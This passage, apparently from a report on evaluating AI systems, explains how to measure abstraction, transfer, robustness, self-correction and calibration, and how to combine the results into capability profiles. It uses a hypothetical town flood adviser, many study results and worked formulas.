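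A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, its grid followed from that rule. The comparison with people is less certain because people saw only images, and nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would also look for patterns in the digits. All three models are also old now, but later models may still rely on digits, since GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 when researchers replaced the digits with symbols.

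An unintended rule can still work, and Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. But these rules tend to stop working on new cases, which gives testers a way to detect them without reading any explanations. Mondorf and colleagues set ten test grids per puzzle instead of the usual few. The best language model in their study, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

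Copying errors could explain part of that gap. A model that has the right rule and draws each grid correctly 90% of the time will get all ten right in about 35% of puzzles (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Ten grids and a written rule together are therefore better evidence than either alone.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. In Qwen3.5-27B, this activity was similar for puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when their rules and layouts differed. Puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts showed weaker similarity. This suggests that the model forms general categories, though not quite the ones the puzzle designers intended. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses these categories to find its answers.

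### Transfer experiments

In a transfer experiment, testers train a system on one kind of task, or show it worked examples, and then test it on another kind. They compare its score with that of a control, an otherwise identical system that had no such training or had the same amount of training on something unrelated.

Suppose the flood adviser solves 40% of a set of traffic problems, and 55% after studying 50 worked problems about water in channels. Another copy solves 50% after studying 50 worked problems about pension rules instead. Then 10 of the 15 points gained came from practice at following worked solutions, and only 5 came from what the adviser learned about water.

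Researchers usually look for transfer from mathematics because developers train models so heavily on it. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other fields.

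To compare models, Huan and colleagues divide the relative gain in other fields by the relative gain in mathematics:

transferability = 100 × (relative gain elsewhere) / (relative gain in mathematics).

If training raises a model's mathematics score by 50% and its scores in other fields by 10%, its transferability is 20. A negative value means that the scores in other fields fell on average.

The models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward for correct answers. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost general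 abilities. So whether training in mathematics improves other abilities seems to depend a good deal on the training method.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference when the test tasks were much closer to the training tasks. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, a model followed a route through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

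| Task with the new rule | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| City route | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The score before further training serves as the control. Without it, the 15.0% in the card game would look like failure rather than a small positive transfer. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is negative transfer, in which training on one version of a task damages the ability to do another. But counting a king as 13 is a modest change, so success here is only weak evidence that a model could apply what it knows about water to traffic.

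A weakness of experiments like these is that the language model has usually already been trained on text about both fields. Further training in mathematics might teach it something new about planning, or might only make it use what it had already learned. Using invented fields would help distinguish between these possibilities.

Claims about transfer often have no control. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team said that recent AI proofs in mathematics draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning, memory and exploration. That may be true, but the models improved at nearly everything in 2026, and two scores can rise together without either ability helping the other.

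### Telling abstraction from transfer

A system may be good at abstraction and bad at transfer. The adviser could learn from past floods how much soaked ground worsens flooding, but fail to apply this to a road network already full of cars, which responds to extra traffic in much the same way.

A test of abstraction can turn into a test of transfer if the system has practised on similar puzzles. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic grids may recognize "delete the top and bottom shapes" as a rule it has seen before. It then has to choose a known rule, which is easier than finding a new one. Private test puzzles don't prevent this, because a new puzzle can use a familiar rule.

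The opposite mistake is also easy to make. If a transfer test includes a few examples from the new field, a system can work out the rule from those and ignore its earlier training. Testers can catch this by varying the training and the examples separately. Suppose the town gets these scores from its adviser on traffic problems:

| | No traffic examples | Three traffic examples |
|---|---|---|
| No training on water | 20% | 60% |
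| Training on water | 45% | 62% |

The rise from 20% to 45% is transfer, provided that training on an unrelated subject doesn't produce the same rise. The rise from 20% to 60% comes from the three examples and is mostly abstraction. If the town had tested only the 20% and 62% conditions, it might have credited the water training with the whole improvement. It would have found a difference of only two points, 60% versus 62%, if it had given everyone the three examples, and would have concluded that almost nothing transfers.

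## Measuring robustness and self-correction

An AI flood adviser may have learned exactly how soaked ground affects a river and still give a worse forecast because a clerk typed the readings in a different order. It may also give different forecasts when the clerk asks the same question twice, and a single test score doesn't show either problem.

### Changing what should not matter

To measure robustness, testers usually follow four steps:

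1. Collect questions that the system has answered correctly.
2. Rewrite each question with one kind of change, such as new names, new numbers, a different order of facts, different wording or an irrelevant detail.
3. Work out the right answer to each new version. Only new numbers should change it.
4. Put the old and new versions to the system several times each and compare the scores.

Suppose the river under a bridge stands at 3.2 metres at noon and rises 20 centimetres an hour, and the question is when it will reach 4 metres. The answer is four o'clock, and it stays the same if the tester renames the bridge, gives the rate before the level or mentions that the bridge is green. If the river starts at 3 metres instead, the answer becomes five o'clock, but the question is no harder.

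Testers have to repeat the old versions because they picked questions the system had just got right. A system with an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions will solve about 80 at first. If the testers ask those 80 again unchanged, it will solve about 64. If they had changed the names in between, they might have blamed the new names for the 16 or so new errors.

One of the best-known robustness tests, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024), turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template was filled in 50 times. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names.

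Some models' scores also varied by 12 to 15 points between their best and worst sets of 100 problems. Chance alone can produce a gap that large, so the lower average is better evidence of fragility. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on 50 such sets would typically spread over about 18 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added details that sounded relevant but weren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65%, though OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time, lost much less.

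In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks, such as by asking for addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100. GPT-4 did much worse on these counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary versions, which suggested that it relied partly on habits learned from common cases. But changing the base would also make addition harder for almost anyone used to base 10, so it tests something closer to transfer than to robustness.

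### Three causes of a drop

When a system does worse on altered questions, it may have memorized the original test items, it may be sensitive to wording, or its score may have varied by chance.

A model can memorize test answers when its training data include the questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping test questions private. They list contamination and random variation between runs among the main sources of uncertainty in estimates of a system's abilities.

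The town can separate the three causes by writing new questions and also rewording both the new and the published ones. Suppose it tests two systems on four sets of 500 questions:

| | Published questions, original wording | Published questions, reworded | New questions, usual wording | New questions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 92% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| System B | 92% | 80% | 91% | 79% |

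Rewording the published questions lowers System A's score by 14 points, while rewording the new ones barely changes it. System A probably memorized the published questions and recognized them by their wording. System B's score drops 12 points when either set is reworded, so it is sensitive to wording but shows no sign of having memorized the test.

With 500 questions in each set, chance will rarely separate two scores near 80% by more than about five points. The one-point gap between System A's scores on the new questions is therefore no evidence of a real difference. With 50 questions in each set, chance could easily produce a gap of 15 points, and the town could conclude very little from the table.

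The comparison also assumes that the new questions are as hard as the published ones. The town can check this by having some hydrologists answer both sets. Similarly, GPT-5.4 Pro's better score on FrontierMath's private problems is evidence against contamination only if those problems weren't easier.

### Rewording requests to newer systems

Newer models are better at ignoring surface changes, but the improvement is uneven. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two agent benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's help desk.

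Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. One rewording turned a formal request for a flight after 11 a.m. into a chatty message from somebody who is "not a morning person". The researchers then divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1.

Sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models, though the newest ones were generally somewhat less sensitive. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the help-desk tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. One likely reason is that the help desk allows only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, while on the open web a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search.

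Most models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random or changed the format of dates and field names. However, these format changes covered only a small range of what can change in practice. Oddly, a model that recovers from a broken tool can still have trouble with a casually worded request.

Comparing average scores before and after rewording as a ratio can hide changes on individual tasks. Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 tasks, and after the tasks are reworded, it fails ten of those but solves ten others. The ratio is 1, although a fifth of the results have changed. Testers should count the changes in both directions and compare them with the number that occur when they repeat the original wording.

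### Repeated runs

Because of the randomness in a model's output, the same question can get different answers. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then over k runs

P(all succeed) = p^k and P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a system has a probability p = 0.9 of succeeding on each of k = 5 independent runs, all five runs succeed 59% of the time, and at least one succeeds 99.999% of the time. A developer could truthfully report 59%, 90% or almost 100% for the same system.

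Each figure suits a different use:

- The average, 90%, suits a system that gives one answer at a time to someone who can cope with an occasional mistake.
- The figure for all five, 59%, suits a system whose every answer matters, such as one that plans five evacuations during a storm with nobody checking them.
- The figure for at least one suits problems where a reliable check can pick out the right answer. A system can write five bus timetables and a validator can reject the bad ones. This figure also comes closest to what a system can do at its best.

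Where answers are easy to compare, the town can also take the most common one. A majority of the five runs would be right about 99% of the time.

These calculations fail if the runs aren't independent. A system might average 90% because it always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest. It would then get all five runs right on 90% of the questions, and five attempts would solve no more questions than one.

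Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics five times each. It averaged 62.4% and got 796 problems, or 29%, right all five times. That share would have been about 9% if every problem had been equally hard and every run independent, and 62% if the model had been perfectly consistent.

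Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with the formula

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a task. A task that the system solves in all five runs scores 1, one that it solves in four scores 0.36 and one that it solves in three scores 0.04. A task that it always fails also scores 1, so C has to appear beside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can depend on how many other people are using the server. On GAIA, the web itself may also change between runs, so the model may not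 cause all of the inconsistency.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, while Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right is also always consistent, but they point out that no current system is close to perfect on realistic tasks, so greater capability may not bring reliability with it. At equal accuracy, a system that always fails on the same known tasks is much easier to work around than one that fails unpredictably.

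Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

A system that makes occasional mistakes can still be dependable if it notices and corrects them. Burnell and colleagues classify noticing mistakes as metacognitive monitoring and correcting them as metacognitive control, a division that comes from human psychology. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the psychologist Nelson described one level of thinking that carries out a task and a higher level that monitors and controls it. For example, judging how confident one is counts as monitoring, and deciding how long to study something counts as control.

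A system can have one ability without the other. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes giving GPT-5-nano a tool that flagged dead web links in its answers. The model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead. With the same tool, 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were dead. Because the tool detected the dead links, GPT-5-nano failed at control.

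Testers can measure monitoring by showing a system a mix of right and wrong answers and asking which are wrong. The right answers are needed because, without them, a system that called every answer wrong would get a perfect score. To measure control, testers can point out an error and ask the system to fix it. They can then ask the system to review its work without a hint, which requires both abilities.

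Elimelech and colleagues' experiment was close to a test of control. An ordinary program read each equation as the model wrote it and checked whether the two sides were equal. If they weren't, the program cut off what followed, inserted a note with the two unequal values but not the solution, and let the model continue.

The checking program raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%, and two other models gained 1.4 and 3.0 points. About 82% of the Qwen model's gain came from problems that it solved in some runs and not in others. The model could already solve these problems, and the checker helped it do so more regularly. The checker couldn't detect a misread question or a bad strategy, so these experiments tested control only for slips in calculation.

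### Revising without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could review and correct their own answers without help. They had GPT-4 solve a problem, review its answer and then answer again. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

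Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. A model stopped this way never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The method requires the correct answers in advance, so the model isn't needed to find them.

Huang and colleagues also objected to comparing methods that generate several answers with methods that generate only one. In one experiment, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers for two rounds, writing nine answers in all, and scored 83.0%. A vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Both methods should therefore use the same amount of computing in a fair test of self-correction.

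Whether revision helps depends on how many errors a system repairs and how many right answers it spoils. If A is its accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that it repairs and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

new accuracy = A + (1 − A) · r − A · s.

Suppose the adviser starts with 70% of its answers right, then corrects 20% of its wrong answers but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 3.5, which gives 72.5%. If it changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones instead, it loses 7 points and ends at 69%.

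Self-correction leaves accuracy unchanged when s = r(1 − A)/A, where A is the starting accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers repaired, and s is the share of right answers spoiled. An adviser that starts at 70% accuracy and repairs 20% of its errors breaks even if it spoils about 8.6% of its right answers. This break-even share falls as starting accuracy rises, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. At 95% accuracy, with the same repair rate, it is about 1.1%.

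*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applied this accounting to 29 open models and three tests. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, 25.5 points, even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. Its first attempt scored only 17.4%, far below what this model normally scores on such problems, so the second attempt may mainly have made up for a poor first one. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers on a reading test and spoiled 159. The small drop in its score would not, on its own, have shown that it could correct errors.

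The wording of the request also matters. Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers and found that a neutral request did the least harm. When the request pushed harder for a change, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found clearer gains with newer models, especially on satisfiability problems. In these problems, a system has to choose "true" or "false" for each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. The other tests in the table below are BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives repaired and spoiled answers as percentages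 of all questions.

| Model and task | First answer right | Repaired | Spoiled | Revised answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, satisfiability | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
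| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

On the satisfiability problems, a model can check each condition and keep a solution that meets them all. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such way to check its answers. About a fifth of them changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but its score stayed nearly the same.

Revision can also become a habit. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns and did slightly worse as a result.

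Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first answer, so a vote among several attempts might have produced some of the same gains. The pattern is still useful to the town, which can ask its adviser to recheck whether every shelter has enough beds, because the adviser can count them. Asking it to reconsider whether the river will rise may just replace one guess with another.

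### One's own errors and other people's

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it doesn't check what it has already written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then had to continue. Some errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3.

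Tsui defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its "own" error) / (success rate after the user's error).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 20% after its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models usually had the information needed to correct the error but continued as if it were true.

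Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which are mostly polished answers. In several common training datasets, the typical answer contains no word like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction.

The 64.5% doesn't show how often models miss errors in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. When models saw their own real mistakes presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognize most of the rest, whatever the source.

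*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* offers a reason for this. In that 2026 experiment, a model was worse at spotting its own wrong answers than wrong answers it had not produced, and the less plausible a wrong answer was, the more easily the model spotted it. A model's own mistakes are naturally plausible to it. Tsui's planted errors remove this difference because the text is the same in both versions.

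Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, also kept the text of an error the same and changed only its apparent source. After a model had made an error, such as writing that 5 × 16 = 96, they asked it to check its work. They either added nothing or repeated the false statement as a user message, a tool result or a note from memory. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the arithmetic errors when nothing was added, but did so in 86.7% of cases when they appeared as notes from memory. Changing the source made a statistically significant difference in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, though each combination had only 30 problems.

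Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model explicitly rejected the false statement. Models often ignored the statement and still worked out the right answer, so changing its source led them to point out more errors but did not necessarily improve their final answers. Explicit corrections are still useful to the town, because if the adviser replaces a wrong water level halfway through a report without saying so, the duty officer may copy the wrong one. To get such corrections, the town can paste a draft into a new conversation, present it as a colleague's work, and ask for the errors.

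### Models trained to reason

Models trained to write long reasoning do much better. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. After an error of its own, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time without such reasoning and 84% of the time with it. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic test, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B pointed out 76.7% of the errors before they changed the source, and the change made no significant difference.

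These models correct many mistakes before they finish their first answer, which leaves fewer for a second attempt to fix. Gemini 3 Pro's small gains fit this explanation, although its first answers were also good enough to leave little room for improvement. A tester who compared only first and second answers would miss most of such a model's corrections and might wrongly conclude that it is poor at self-correction.

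Planting an error early in the reasoning, as Jia and Mu did, avoids this problem. But most companies don't let outsiders insert text into a model's own answer, so such experiments mostly use open models, and few test the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Calibration

Monitoring also includes judging how likely an answer is to be right. To measure calibration, the match between a system's confidence and its accuracy, testers group answers by confidence and calculate

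calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose the adviser gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 16 are right. There is no error in the first group, where accuracy is also 90%. Accuracy in the other group is 40%, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

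A well-calibrated system can still assign the same confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones. If the adviser gives every forecast 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, it has no calibration error, but the duty officer can't tell which forecasts to check. She also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so testers should also report them separately.

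Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matched its actual success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures, had generally improved on the help-desk tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

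Mistakes in a test can make a system look overconfident. Of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Excluding those tasks improved the models' measured calibration, because some confident, correct answers had been marked wrong.

### Guessing when the answer is not known

A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can decline to answer, but leading models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer correctly.

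Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The guessing rate doesn't measure how much each model knows. Suppose one model can answer 80 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the other 20, giving about 12 wrong answers. Another can answer only 40 and guesses on 11% of the other 60, giving about 7 wrong answers. When they answer, the first is wrong about 13% of the time (12 of 92) and the second about 15% (7 of 47). Their answers are about equally trustworthy, even though their guessing rates are very different. Testers should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer as three separate numbers.

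Guessing is partly a propensity, since a system may know that it is unsure and answer anyway. Many tests encourage this by giving no points for "I don't know" and taking none away for a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, a system gains by answering only when its probability p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the system should always guess, but if they carry a penalty of 4 points, it should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. The town can tell its adviser about the penalty and ask for its confidence with every answer. An adviser that answers at 50% confidence is failing to adjust for the penalty. If it answers only when it reports 90% confidence but is right half the time, it is badly calibrated.

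## Combining the results into a profile

The town now has a depth curve for its flood adviser, scores for abstraction and transfer, and several measures of robustness and self-correction. The council will want a single answer about how good the adviser is, but every way of combining these results into one loses information.

### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues use the simplest method. Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means the system is an AGI.

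| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Abilities within a domain can have different weights, although the domains themselves are weighted equally. In on-the-spot reasoning, finding rules is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. A system that couldn't plan at all might therefore score 99%, even though the town couldn't use it to write an evacuation order.

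Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If they had left out speed, GPT-5 would have scored 54 of 90 points, or 60%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would score 50%.

A domain's score also can't rise once a system has full marks. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, and models have since saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the total can't reflect that improvement.

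The AGI score comes from a list of tasks, not a fixed test. Graders judge whether a system can do each task, using the best evaluations they can find, and their totals may differ. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area on the list, a higher standard than a college degree. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier proposals of this kind lack robust comparisons with real people.

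The 57% is also out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November Jolakoski and colleagues were still using the 2025 scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed, without scoring it, that GPT-5.4 with an agent harness would beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% in every domain. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

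### Penalizing weak domains

When testers add up points, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no points for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the type of average instead. If s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, written as fractions, the generalized mean is

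M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more a weak domain pulls the result down. For a system that scores 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in another, the three averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18. A system that scores 0.5 in both gets 0.5 on all three.

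Fourati's final measure is the average height of the curve M(p) between p = −1 and p = 1. GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%. The GPT-5 calculation started from a total of 58% instead of 57%.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which makes any product of its scores zero and would require dividing by zero to compute the harmonic mean. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with one millionth. The first column below applies this rule to the ten scores in the table above. The other two columns show the results if GPT-5 had scored slightly or moderately better on storage and the same on everything else.

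| Type of average | Storage 0% | Storage 1% | Storage 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 15% | 39% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 23% | 36% | 54% |

The 15% in the first column depends on the choice of one millionth. It would be 31% with one thousandth and 0% with a true zero. Raising the storage score from 0% to 1% adds 13 points to the final measure, although no memory test is likely to distinguish those scores reliably.

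The zero for storage is also partly a judgement. A model can seem to remember last week's conversation because its harness puts the old text back into its context. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and don't regard it as real memory. A tester who scored the whole system might give storage 30%, which would more than double Fourati's measure.

Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things. A competition entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 a year later, which does not mean it was 91% of the way to general intelligence.

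A severe weakness can cripple a system, as Fourati rightly says, but only in tasks that need the missing ability. A flood adviser doesn't need to hear music to forecast well. It makes more sense to apply the weakest-link rule to each task, as Zhou and colleagues do when they compare a question's demands with a system's abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) similarly combines eight capabilities using a "soft minimum", which gives the weakest one the most weight. Semantic memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest capabilities, and action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence were among the weakest. This order was largely the same for every system tested, though the two Gemini 3 models were the strongest overall.

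### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues would report where a system stands among people instead of how many points it has. They propose three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, stay private, differ in format and range from easy to hard for people. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
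2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school degree.
3. For each faculty, work out the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The ten percentages are its cognitive profile.

They describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They would want to examine that last result further before drawing conclusions from it.

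These thresholds are stricter than they sound. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (0.5^10). People's abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty, which is a significant weakness under the first description.

A percentile also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Suppose twelve hydrologists all score between 88% and 92% on the town's abstraction test and the adviser scores 87%. The adviser ranks below all of them, but it may be only one point behind the lowest. On the depth test, the hydrologists might range from 20% to 90%, and an adviser with 55% could rank in the middle while scoring 35 points below the best. The town should therefore publish the raw scores too.

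Besides contamination and random variation between runs, Burnell and colleagues list two sources of uncertainty: tasks that are poorly worded or too similar to each other, and tests that fail to isolate the faculty they are supposed to measure. The size of the human sample also matters. With 100 people, a system truly at the 50th percentile could easily appear anywhere from the 40th to the 60th.

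The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 proposal describe hypothetical systems, because good tests did not exist for half of the faculties. To get such tests, they announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It had separate tracks for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and the organizers planned to announce the results on June 1.

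*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, an entry by the blogger zxsimon, who won a prize for executive functions. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku once spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", and then that it had to finish what it had started.

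All five people who tried the games found them easy, but five people are too few to establish a percentile. A system that outperforms only 55% of the population has about a 5% chance of beating five random people (0.55^5), so even beating all five would leave its percentile very uncertain. zxsimon also doubts that the scores predict how well a model will do in real use, and worries that they depend on how a tester words the instructions.

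*AwarenessBench* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that Burnell and colleagues want. It tested language models and three groups of people, all with at least a secondary education, on 13 cognitive functions. The models beat all three groups on nine of them but lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. Scores typically differed by about 9 points between the human groups and 45 points between the models. Some of that contrast may arise because averaging hides the differences within each human group.

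### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychological testing, estimates how hard each question is as well as how able each test-taker is. Burnell and colleagues suggest it as a more sophisticated way to calculate the score for a faculty. The three-parameter version adds guessing to the capability formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use:

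P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

As in that formula, θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability near b. The new parameter, c, is the chance that a system with very little ability answers the question correctly.

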